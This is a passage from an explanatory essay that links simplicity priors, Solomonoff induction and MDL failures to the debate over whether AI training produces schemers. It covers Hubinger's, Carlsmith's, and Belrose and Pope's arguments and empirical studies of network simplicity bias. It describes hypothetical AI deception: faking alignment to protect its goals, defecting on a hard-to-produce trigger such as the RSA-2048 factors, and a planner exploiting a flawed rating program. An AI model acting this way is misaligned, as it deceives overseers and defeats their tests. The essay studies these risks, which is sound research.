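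On finite data the constant may matter a great deal. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, but not by tens of thousands. A few hundred bits are trivial for the text of *War and Peace*, his example. But if one hypothesis is 50 bits shorter than another, Solomonoff's prior favours it by 2⁵⁰ to one, or about a million billion to one. A change of language that shifts the gap by 200 bits could turn these into odds of 2¹⁵⁰ to one against it.

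Enough data will overcome a bad choice of language if the hypotheses predict different data. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that when Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence that follows a computable rule, changing the language changes the number of errors only by a constant. With little data, however, the choice can determine the prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some language makes that continuation the expected one. They suggest putting existing knowledge in front of the sequence so that it is no longer short. This should help when that knowledge is relevant to the question.

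Agreeing on a natural language would also help, but nobody has found a way to define one. One could require the language to have a short interpreter on some reference machine, but somebody must then choose that machine, as Leike's thesis notes. A bad choice of language has worse effects when the learner also acts. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that an unlucky choice can cause drastic misbehaviour in AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose its actions. One reason is that the agent may avoid the actions whose results would correct its prior.

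People who never mention programs still have to decide what to count when they judge simplicity. When astronomers postulated Neptune to explain the irregular orbits of other planets, they added an object but kept the laws of motion simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simplicity uses this case to show that there is often a trade-off between having few entities and having simple laws. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes models with few components from models that allow few outcomes. Quantum electrodynamics, for example, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions.

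Even the number of parameters can be a poor measure of simplicity. Dubova and colleagues give an example in which polynomials of different degrees are fitted to points from a cubic curve and then used to predict new points. The cubic predicts well and the polynomial of degree 20 predicts badly, but the polynomial of degree 1,000 predicts well again. This is probably because the fitting procedure produces a smooth curve when it has so many to choose from.

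Some critics would abandon description length altogether. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, an essay on an online forum, argues that program length reflects how a theory is written, not what it claims about the world. It proposes dividing the prior evenly among broad theories, then dividing each theory's share among its specific versions. If one theory has 10 versions and another has 1,000, each theory gets half the prior, so each version of the first gets 5 per cent and each version of the second gets 0.05 per cent. This gives the less flexible theory an advantage without anyone explicitly building one in. But the essay acknowledges that it isn't clear what counts as a broad theory. Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy could be two theories, or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles.

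### A learner that never finds the good rule

Statisticians call a model *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally can't fix misspecification. Under suitable conditions, Bayesian learning then settles on the candidate closest to the truth, measured by how many extra bits it needs to record the data. That candidate may be good enough. But Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proved that a learner can keep using bad rules forever even when a good one is available.

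Their learner has to predict a yes-or-no label from a list of features. One good rule is wrong in 20 per cent of cases. There are also infinitely many bad rules, each wrong in, say, 35 per cent. Thirty per cent of cases are easy, and every bad rule gets them right. On the remaining, hard cases, each bad rule's answer is no better than a separate coin toss.

The learner follows the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle. It picks the rule for which the bits needed to specify it and the bits needed to correct its errors have the smallest total. The good rule takes few bits to specify, but it gets a fifth of the cases wrong. Recording which ones takes about 0.72 bits per case, so after 10,000 cases the rule's total is roughly 7,200 bits.

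About 7,000 of those cases are hard. Any given bad rule has only a 2^−7,000 chance of getting them all right, but there are infinitely many bad rules, so we can expect one of the first 2^7,000 or so to do it. With the kind of prior that Grünwald and Langford use, specifying the rule at position k in the list takes about log₂ k bits, so specifying this one takes about 7,000. It needs no corrections, so its total is lower than the good rule's. The learner therefore picks a rule that is wrong in 35 per cent of new cases.

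By 20,000 cases the lucky rule has made thousands of errors, but another rule further down the list has made none. Its description length is about 14,000 bits, compared with 14,400 for the good rule, so the learner keeps changing its choice and never improves. In the proof, the bad rules can have error rates of up to about 36 per cent when the best rule's rate is 20 per cent. The proof also covers Bayesian learners that average over the rules, and it holds even if the prior gives the good rule a probability of 99 per cent.

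The learner fails because its model falsely assumes that labels come from one rule plus errors that are equally likely in every case, so it can't represent different error rates for easy and hard cases. If the labels had come from the good rule with a constant error rate, Bayesian learning would have found that rule with almost any prior.

Oddly, a method designed to favour simplicity ends up with an enormously complicated rule. Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, separates the question of how to measure simplicity from the question of how to trade it off against other virtues, and here the trade-off is at fault. Grünwald and Langford show that a different one works. It picks the rule with the lowest value of

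error rate so far + √[(ln(1/P) + ln m) / 2m]

where P is the rule's prior probability and m the number of cases. After 10,000 cases, the lucky rule scores about 0.49. The good rule scores about 0.22 if its prior is one half, so it wins easily.

The example is artificial, because it needs an infinite list of rules and a prior that falls slowly along the list. The problem disappears in the long run if the list is finite, and shrinks if the prior is steeper. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the same failure in ordinary curve fitting. In their simplest simulation, half of the points scatter around a flat line and the other half lie exactly on it at a single spot, while the model assumes equal scatter everywhere. The flat line is the best answer available, but as the sample grew, the Bayesian learner gave most of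 its probability to increasingly complex curves. They largely fixed this by raising the likelihood to a power below one, which gives the data less weight relative to the prior. They call for further study of whether such failures occur with real data.

A true model can also lead to a wrong answer if the number of unknowns grows with the data, as in Neyman and Scott's measurements and the no-common-mechanism model.

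### A shortcut that is 50 bits shorter

A learner may also hold on to a wrong rule for a long time without any such defect. In an invented example, a learner using description length chooses between the true rule, which makes no errors, and a proxy that is K = 50 bits shorter. The proxy is wrong in a fraction e = 0.001 of cases, and each error costs c = 7 bits to correct. (The cost is exactly 7 bits if the learner assumes a fixed error rate of 1 in 129, since a right answer is then 128, or 2⁷, times as probable as a wrong one.) After n cases, the proxy's errors have cost c × e × n bits on average, which exceeds its head start when

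n > K / (ce) = 50 / (7 × 0.001) ≈ 7,143

Seven errors offset only 49 bits of the proxy's 50-bit advantage, so it takes an eighth to tip the balance to the true rule. The eighth arrives after 8,000 cases on average. In Bayesian terms, the proxy starts with odds of 2⁵⁰ to one in its favour, and each error divides them by 128. After eight errors, the odds are 64 to one in favour of the true rule.

The preference for the shorter rule misleads the learner for thousands of cases, but the method is consistent, so the learner eventually switches to the correct rule. A change of language that gave the proxy another 200 bits of advantage would delay the switch until about 35,714 cases but not prevent it. A lower error rate would also only delay the switch, to over 714,000 cases if e is 0.00001.

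If e is zero, the learner never switches from the proxy to the true rule. The two rules agree on every case it sees, though they might disagree on others, so the odds stay at 2⁵⁰ to one however much of this data it gets. Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*. No other method could do better from the same data alone, so the choice depends entirely on the prior. A change of language that reversed the prior odds would therefore reverse the choice permanently.

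A prior can still be reasonable in such a case if there is evidence for it. Sober finds an example in a 1966 book by the biologist George Williams. When wolves attack, musk oxen form a circle with the adult males on the outside. Some biologists thought this behaviour had evolved for the good of the group. Williams suggested that each animal does what is best for itself, with large males standing their ground and smaller animals fleeing to the middle. Both accounts would explain the circle, and Williams preferred his own as more parsimonious. On Sober's reading, his real reason was a fact about populations, that selection between groups needs a combination of conditions that rarely occur together. That fact justifies giving the group explanation a low prior, unless a species turns out to meet the conditions.

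Inconsistency differs from non-identifiability because the data do contain the answer. Likelihood finds the true tree from the same characters that lead parsimony to a wrong one, and Grünwald and Langford's alternative score finds the good rule from the same cases that defeat MDL. The three problems therefore call for different remedies:

| | Slow correction | Non-identifiability | Inconsistency |
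|---|---|---|---|
| Can data of this kind separate the hypotheses? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effect of more data of the same kind | The learner eventually switches to the true hypothesis | None | The learner keeps choosing wrong hypotheses |
| What would help | More data | A different kind of data, or evidence for the prior | A better model or method |

In practice, slow correction can be hard to distinguish from non-identifiability. If the proxy's error rate is 0.00001, there is a 95 per cent chance that 5,000 cases include no errors, which leaves the learner with the same record as if the rate were zero. Another 5,000 cases would probably not settle the matter. Someone who can construct cases on which the two rules disagree needs only a handful, since eight errors are enough to overcome a head start of 50 bits.

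## Why might training favour simple but unintended goals?

Developers can tell which of two rules a learner has picked up by testing it on a few cases where the rules disagree. But they may be unable to produce such cases for a schemer, which has an incentive to pass their tests. In the discussion that follows *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a reader suggests testing the model on unusual inputs. Evan Hubinger, the AI safety researcher who gave the talk, replies that a schemer could behave well until it sees an input that is easy to recognise but hard to produce. His example, borrowed from the researcher Paul Christiano, is the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A model could check the factors by multiplying them, but nobody has found them, so no developer could put them in a test.

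A schemer may therefore behave exactly like an honest model, one that pursues the intended goal for its own sake, on every case that developers can construct. Because of this non-identifiability, the outcome depends on the *inductive biases* of training, the tendencies that lead it to one model rather than another when both fit the data equally well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly describes inductive biases as determining which goals carry over to new situations. Of the three factors that could together produce a deceptive model, the team is most uncertain about inductive biases.

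There are two arguments that training's biases favour schemers. The simplicity argument is that a schemer can have a simpler goal than an honest model, while the counting argument is that there are more ways to be a schemer than to be an honest model. People often treat these as one argument, but an objection that defeats one may not defeat the other.

### The cheapest goal

Hubinger's 2022 talk presents the simplicity argument with a toy model. He supposes that every capable AI has a world model, which is its knowledge of how things work, an optimiser, which searches for plans, and a goal that the plans serve. The complexity of the whole is then a sum:

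complexity of the AI = world model + optimiser + goal

Any AI that does well on hard tasks has to understand the world and plan competently, so Hubinger treats the first two terms as the same for every candidate. Only the goal differs, so he compares the simplest goal each kind of AI could have.

An AI with the intended goal built in needs a full description of that goal. A simpler design uses a pointer, such as "do whatever this person wants", and leaves the details to the world model. But the pointer must identify exactly the right thing. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother, a short rule that gives the wrong answer if a human hatched the egg. An AI might point to whatever a certain computer has stored, or to whatever the head of the company says, and each such error would lose it some reward in training. The pointer has to be longer to rule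 out all these errors.

A schemer needs only some goal that extends far into the future, such as having as many paperclips as possible. While it is running, it works out what training rewards and does that as a means to its own end, so none of this has to be built into its goal. As the intended goal gets more complicated, the honest designs do too, but the schemer does not. Hubinger concludes that the schemer must eventually be the simplest design.

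This conclusion depends on the intended goal being complicated, which it may not be. Developers who want an AI to collect gold coins could describe that goal briefly. Predicting the next word of a text is also a simple goal, and Hubinger gives this as his main reason for guessing that training on prediction alone won't produce schemers. Carlsmith doesn't see why predicting the next word should be much simpler than getting reward, a goal that models trained in other ways could have. The argument is stronger for an AI meant to be helpful, harmless and honest, because nobody knows how to define those words briefly.

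### Lines of code or parameters

Hubinger usually measures simplicity by how much code it would take to write down the algorithm a network has learned. Carlsmith calls this *re-writing simplicity*, because it involves imagining the algorithm rewritten in a programming language such as Python. The length of the code depends on the language, and Carlsmith isn't sure that this is harmless here. He has reason to worry, because two goals may differ in length by only a few dozen bits, whereas Kolmogorov expected a change of language to alter the length by hundreds.

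Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by how many of the network's parameters an algorithm uses, which he calls *parameter simplicity*. This avoids having to choose a language, though he leaves open exactly how to count the parameters. It also suggests why training might favour simplicity, since a network that uses fewer parameters for one job has more left for others and so can earn more reward. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling reason to expect such a bias. The argument supports Hubinger's measure only to the extent that algorithms with short code also use few parameters.

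Without some such measure, the claim that training favours simplicity means very little. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that any set of prior probabilities amounts to a simplicity bias in some language. One can always construct a code that describes an outcome of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits, so that the most probable outcomes have the shortest descriptions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) similarly explains that every method of prediction corresponds to some measure of description length.

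Neural networks may succeed partly because they favour simple patterns and the world is mostly simple, but Carlsmith points out that this explanation doesn't extend readily to goals. A simple guess about physics may be more accurate than a complicated one, but there is no true goal for an AI to guess, so favouring simple goals would not make it more accurate about anything. The bias might still affect goals as a side effect of how networks store information, but their success at prediction is weak evidence that it does.

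### A million parameters, or fifty

Carlsmith tries to estimate how many parameters a schemer's simpler goal could save. He imagines a model with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1 per cent of them, or ten billion, to represent concepts as complex as honesty. If there are at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes about a million parameters on average. If the simplest schemer's goal takes one parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal saves at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model's capacity.

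Even this is too generous to the argument, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty. It has to understand what its developers want in order to pretend to want it too. The argument therefore depends on how much extra machinery a model needs to pursue a concept it already has. Carlsmith's example is *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, which is presumably a more complicated concept than pleasure. It isn't obvious that someone who has learned both concepts needs more machinery to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

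Robert Kirk had made a sharper version of this objection in a comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. To score well, a schemer must be able to represent what training rewards and plan to achieve it, so its world model must already contain something that a goal can point to. A model that isn't a schemer can use the same pointer for its goal, so the two goals may be about equally simple. This seems right, but the simple alternative to a schemer may be a model that seeks reward rather than an honest one, and training may reward things that the developers never intended.

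The simplicity argument can still hold despite the objection if some concepts are easier to point to than others. Carlsmith describes a numbered database of concepts, in which lower numbers take fewer bits to write down. Suppose the intended goal is at location 12,634, reward is at 35,364, and some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100. Since location k takes about log₂ k bits, the schemer's pointer is at least 7 bits shorter than the honest model's. The schemer has this advantage because almost any concept can serve as its goal, including the one with the lowest number. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to make the argument, although he doubts that networks contain anything much like a database.

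To put an upper limit on a schemer's simplicity advantage, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a million billion), so 50 bits are enough to give each one its own address. If the encoding is reasonably efficient, the honest goal has an address of about average length, and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model's capacity, and Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is probably very small.

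Whether 50 is a small number depends on how a saving affects the outcome of training. If training favours simpler models because they have parameters to spare, a saving of 50 is tiny, since no network would earn noticeably more reward with 50 extra parameters. But Carlsmith understands Hubinger to be assuming that training selects each model with a probability that depends on its simplicity. If every extra bit halves that probability, as in Solomonoff's prior, then a 7-bit advantage makes the schemer over 100 times as probable, and a 50-bit advantage makes it about a million billion times as probable. Nobody seems to have measured how much each extra bit changes the probability for the goals of a trained network, so someone could accept the same estimate and either dismiss the argument or find it overwhelming.

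Hubinger uses this conversion between bits and odds when he says that alignment researchers are "some number of bits underwater". If training favours schemers by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to one, he thinks a modest measure such as combining several models might be enough to overcome it. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training fundamentally. In 2022 he did not know which figure was closer.

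### "Maximize hydrogen"

Carlsmith also tests the simplicity argument by what it predicts. If training selects strongly for simple goals, and the path it takes through possible models doesn't affect the result, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal. For a model that understands physics, that might be something like "maximize hydrogen". A model trained only to collect gold coins would end up with that goal even if hydrogen had never come up in training.

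He finds this hard to believe, and most stories about schemers give them goals with some connection to training. The model that collected coins ends up with the goal of having gold objects for all time. A defender of the argument could say that concepts that matter in training become easier to use as goals, but this would also make non-schemers' goals simpler, because few things matter more in training than the intended goal and the reward.

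Strong selection for simplicity also gives a model less reason to scheme. One of a schemer's usual reasons for performing well in training is to stop training from changing its goals. If training keeps replacing each goal with a simpler one however well the model performs, a schemer whose goal is not yet the simplest can't protect it this way.

Hubinger has another argument for the case in which the route training takes affects the outcome. A model starts with rough proxy goals, perhaps including a faulty way of recognising gold coins. As it learns about the world, its understanding of what training rewards becomes more accurate than its proxy goals. Gradient descent could close the gap by correcting the proxies one by one, or by replacing them with an accurate pointer to what training rewards, but both would take many steps. It could instead extend a proxy goal further into the future. A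 model that wants gold coins for all time has a reason to do whatever training rewards, so it immediately starts using everything it knows about what training rewards. Hubinger thinks this change is the most likely because it is small and raises the reward quickly.

That account avoids the hydrogen problem, because the schemer's goal grows out of training. However, it depends on the size of a change to an existing model rather than the simplicity of the finished goal. Kirk doubts that the change is small. The model must already be able to plan over long periods, and some proxy goals, such as a habit of finishing up as the time for a task runs out, have no obvious long-term version.

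### Counting the ways to be a schemer

The counting argument doesn't need schemers to be simple. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger introduces it with three figures from Christian history. Christ wants what God wants by nature, and Hubinger says there is essentially only one way to be like that. Martin Luther uses the Bible to learn what God wants, and there are several ways to use a Bible as a guide. Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to behave as God wishes because of what may happen otherwise. Someone like Pascal, who corresponds to a schemer, could care about anything and still behave well, so there are a huge number of possible Pascals.

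Carlsmith's report puts the argument more formally. To score well, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He doesn't endorse it, because training might favour one kind of model even if there are fewer of them. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which he admits is "not especially principled". In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

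In reply, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) uses the same reasoning to reach the false conclusion that training should produce networks that merely memorise their training examples. A network that has learned a general rule must give particular answers to new questions, but one that has only memorised its examples can give any answers, so there are far more networks of the memorising kind. In practice, networks routinely learn rules that work on new examples.

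Their example is a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers. With numbers from 0 to 9,999, there are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. The network trained on 992 problems. Among all the functions that get those 992 right, only one in 19,999 gets any given new problem right, and the share that get even half of the new problems right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to calculate. Yet the network did well on problems it had never seen, which would be almost impossible judging by the count alone.

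Neural networks can represent functions that fit their training examples but fail on new ones, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain why they generalise. Belrose and Pope cite evidence for this from Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. The networks scored almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on the others. Many of them had weights close to those of a network that ordinary training had found, which classified 98.5 per cent of new examples correctly. Ordinary training somehow avoids the bad solutions, even though many are nearby.

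### From "more" to "more probable"

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice because manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often. Elsewhere, the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we list the possible goals of an AI one by one, nearly all of them belong to schemers, so scheming gets a probability close to one. If we list only "schemer" and "not a schemer", it gets one half. The same difficulty arises when a measure of simplicity depends on what we choose to count.

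Carlsmith responds with a story about Bob, who went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it is sensible to think he may well have gone to a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that Bob also spent an afternoon playing golf, although the town has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting leisure venues would have misled us about his afternoon, but this tells us little about what he likes to eat. Likewise, the fact that networks don't merely memorise shows that training favours some solutions over others, but not that it disfavours schemers.

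Carlsmith replies that to show this, one would have to name a property that makes training favour general rules, and then show that schemers lack it. The most obvious candidate is simplicity, which leads back to the simplicity argument. He adds that direct evidence about what gradient descent favours would quickly outweigh any counting argument, and that he would rather people looked for that evidence.

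The parody is a good reply to the strict argument, which would be sound only if the number of models of each kind determined how probable that kind was. It is less effective against the hazy version, which claims only that we shouldn't dismiss schemers without a reason. Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability that schemers arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for schemers can't establish a probability that low without positive evidence that training avoids them.

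### Hubinger's weighted count

Hubinger accepts that the simple count fails, but says he had a different one in mind. His version weights each k-bit program by 2^−k, the chance of producing it with coin tosses, as Solomonoff's prior does.

An example with invented numbers shows why a network should learn a general rule instead of memorising. Suppose that each extra bit needed to specify a program halves its probability, and that the general rule takes 20 bits. Memorising the examples takes 40 bits, and specifying how to answer new questions takes another 30. Those 30 bits allow 2³⁰ different memorising programs, about a billion, but they also make each one less probable by the same factor, so together the programs have a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. The general rule has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, which is about a million times as high.

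Hubinger then applies the same method to goals. Let the simplest honest goal take a bits. Let l be the number of bits needed to give a model some long-term goal or other, and b the number needed to specify which one:

| | Bits | Number of versions | Probability of each | Probability of all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest goal | a = 20 | 1 | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Schemer's goal | l + b = 10 + 15 | 2¹⁵ | 2⁻²⁵ | 2⁻¹⁰ |

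Each schemer's goal is longer than the honest model's and 1/32 as probable. But there are 32,768 schemers, so a schemer of some kind is 1,024 times as probable as the honest model. The counting argument can therefore succeed even where the simplicity argument, which compares individual goals, fails. The counting argument requires l to be smaller than a, and Hubinger thinks it is.

This answers the parody, because the method that predicts schemers also predicts that networks will learn general rules. Hubinger says that networks' tendency to find short patterns instead of memorising is the whole reason he expects deception. But the result depends on l and a, and nobody knows either number. If Kirk is right that a model can adopt a pointer it already has, a could be very small. If a were 8 bits and everything else stayed the same, the honest model would be four times as probable as all the schemers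 together.

One of the two critics replied that giving short programs more weight is hardly indifference, since it assumes from the start that they are more probable. The critic also objected that training doesn't search through programs of different lengths, but adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and number of steps are fixed. Hubinger concedes that the biases of real networks are not purely a matter of simplicity. He treats his calculation as a first approximation, and replied that the weights in the count should be chosen to match how real networks behave. The argument then needs measurements of real networks, which the mathematics of random programs can't provide.

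### Can a goal be swapped?

Both arguments vary an AI's goal while keeping the rest of the AI fixed, as though the goal were a separate component. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces this separation. A system that can pursue any goal has to retain a lot of knowledge that is useless for its actual goal, while a network trained for one task can take shortcuts. Belrose and Pope see goals as summaries people give of behaviour. On this view, an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and there may be no further fact about what it really wants.

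Belrose and Pope compare the opposite view to an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who attacked the theory of natural selection because it couldn't determine whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Both descriptions fit every snap that helped the frog's ancestors survive. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution only had to produce frogs that caught enough flies where frogs live, whichever description is correct, and that training likewise only has to produce AIs that behave well enough in the conditions they meet. But a frog in a room full of black dots would go hungry however we describe its goals, so the analogy is reassuring only if an AI is used in conditions like those it was trained in.

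Even an explicit objective may not amount to a goal in the worrying sense. In another of their examples, a hospital's software generates plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the software searches more plans, it will probably find ones that exploit flaws in the rating program, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. Belrose and Pope see no reason for it to plan to blackmail the hospital's managers.

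Carlsmith thinks this underrates goals. People buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and they have the destination in mind while they plan. If an AI plans for the results it wants as strategic people do, it has a goal in a strong enough sense for the argument. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger idea if models have goals only in a weak sense. His own estimates assume a goal-directed model, so part of the disagreement is over whether to grant that assumption.

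### Simplicity arguments for honest models

Some simplicity considerations favour honest models. A schemer has to work out how its behaviour in training serves its long-term goal, and decide when to stop pretending. This extra reasoning may require extra parameters, in which case the world model and optimiser in Hubinger's sum differ between candidates. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith says that this disadvantage seems to him more important than any advantage from a simpler goal.

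Extra reasoning also takes time. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger concedes that a schemer needs at least a couple more steps than an honest model to reach the same answer, so a bias towards fast computation would favour honesty. He doesn't expect this to help much, because developers build large models precisely so that they can do more computation. He cites a translation experiment with networks of different sizes, in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data perfectly did worst on new text. But size and speed are not the same thing, and the experiment shows only that making a network as small as possible harms its performance on new text. As another commenter pointed out, computation is always limited, so training might still favour the faster models among those that generalise well.

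Belrose and Pope mention two other biases. Deep networks behave somewhat like a collection of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to learn. Networks also favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving. This second point is weaker if the model plans because, as Carlsmith observes, a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. Similarly, a chess player who suddenly sacrifices a queen has not changed strategy. Whether such a model counts as simple depends on whether we measure its behaviour or the procedure that generates it.

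Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument by arguing that training should prefer a network that memorises to one that generalises, because the memorising network could follow a very simple rule on new examples, such as always giving the same answer. Carlsmith answers that the rule as a whole isn't simple, because it has to fit the training examples and then switch to something completely different. He seems to be right. In the addition example, the memorising network would need to store 992 answers as well as the constant answer, whereas a short procedure for adding covers every case.

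### A version for reinforcement learning

The most developed restatement of the simplicity argument replaces program length with a quantity that researchers can estimate for a real network. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The paper's measure of complexity, the *local learning coefficient*, describes how precisely the weights must be set. The coefficient is low if many nearby settings work almost as well.

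They call the amount by which a model's expected reward falls short of the best possible its *regret*. Suppose that one policy, or way of behaving, is simpler than another but has higher regret. Let Δλ be the difference in complexity, ΔG the difference in regret and n the number of training episodes. For an idealised Bayesian learner with plenty of data, the simpler policy is the more probable one as long as

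Δλ > (n / ln n) × ΔG

For example, if the better policy's complexity is 100 higher and its regret 0.01 lower, the learner switches to it after about 117,000 episodes. If its regret is 0.001 lower, the switch takes about 1.4 million. Developers who stop training before the switch get the simpler policy, which may be one they didn't intend. Elliott and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small network trained to find cheese in a grid. It first learned to head for the corner where the cheese often was, and later for the cheese itself. Its estimated complexity rose at each stage.

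A perfect schemer loses no reward in training, so for a schemer and an honest model ΔG is zero and the learner never switches. The formula for the learner's probabilities implies that the odds in favour of the simpler policy then grow in proportion to n raised to the power Δλ. With a difference in complexity of just 1, going from a thousand episodes to a million makes the odds a thousand times larger. More data therefore strengthens the preference for the simpler policy, whereas it left the odds unchanged in the earlier example of a proxy that never made a mistake. This happens because the learner compares regions of weights, and the simpler policy's region, which needs less precision, shrinks more slowly as the data accumulate.

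The theory doesn't establish whether that policy is the schemer's or the honest one. Elliott and colleagues suggest that acquiring resources could be useful in so many training environments that a general habit of doing so would be simpler than a separate strategy for each, but they don't measure this. Their theorem also assumes that a model can never, through luck, earn more than the best policy would earn on average, and they leave open how closely gradient descent resembles the idealised learner.

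If the theory does apply, developers might be able to use it. *Patterning* (2026) proposes choosing training data that makes undesirable solutions more complex, and therefore less likely to emerge. To do this for a goal such as seeking power, researchers would first have to identify the structures inside the network that correspond to that goal.

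## Does training in fact favour simple solutions?

Hubinger's weighted count assumes that each extra bit needed to describe a program halves its probability. Nobody seems to have tested that assumption on goals, but since 2018 researchers have tested something like it on small neural networks with very simple tasks. These networks tend to learn simple solutions, but researchers still disagree about how much of this bias comes from gradient descent, and their measures of simplicity sometimes conflict.

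### Networks with random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network before any training. It had seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network could compute almost all of them. The team set the weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared again and again, and these were all simple. If every function had been equally probable, the team would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. They estimated that the probabilities of the functions span 39 orders of magnitude.

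To measure simplicity, they wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and calculated its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low for strings with the kind of repetition that file compression programs exploit. Other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

The bias arises because far more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one. For instance, if the number that a network adds at its last step is negative enough, the output is always 0 and the other weights hardly matter. Producing an arbitrary list of 128 answers constrains the weights much more. Programs made by tossing coins show a similar bias. Suppose a machine reads a string of 100 random bits but ignores everything after the end of the program. A particular 20-bit program begins 2⁸⁰ of the possible strings, and a particular 40-bit program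 begins only 2⁶⁰, so the shorter one is about a million times as probable.

Developers don't choose weights at random, so the same research group tested whether training favours the same functions as random choice does. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and classifying film reviews, and recorded how often training arrived at each function. They then estimated how often each function would appear if someone drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training examples. The two sets of frequencies matched closely for several versions of gradient descent. The team concluded that the bias comes mainly from how weights translate into functions, and that gradient descent adds only small corrections. Their estimates relied on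 an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

### How strong the bias has to be

A network that favours simple functions could still generalise well for some unrelated reason. To rule this out, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied the strength of the bias in a type of network where spreading the random starting weights more widely weakens it. They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training half, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than guessing on the rest. When the target function was simple, the networks with the strong bias generalised well and those with the weaker bias did significantly worse. All the networks did badly when the target was very complex.

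Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This still didn't offset the number of complex functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the networks with the stronger bias, the probability of each function roughly halved with each extra bit. This cancelled out the doubling, so a random network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one.

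Hubinger's halving rule therefore has some support, at least for networks with seven inputs. But his conclusion depends heavily on how much each extra bit reduces a goal's probability. In the earlier example, where each schemer's goal was five bits longer than the honest model's, halving made schemers 1,024 times as probable in total as the honest model. If each extra bit divided the probability by four instead, they would be only 32 times as probable, and if it divided it by eight, they would be equally probable. A stronger bias towards simplicity favours the honest model here because its goal is shorter than any single schemer's.

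### What gradient descent adds

Weighted counts are a fair guide to training only if gradient descent ends up roughly where a random choice among well-fitting weights would. The *volume hypothesis* is the related claim that solutions which work on new data fill more of the space of weights than those which don't. Earlier tests conflicted. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and found that these networks generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used much more data and found that typical well-fitting weights often did as well as trained ones.

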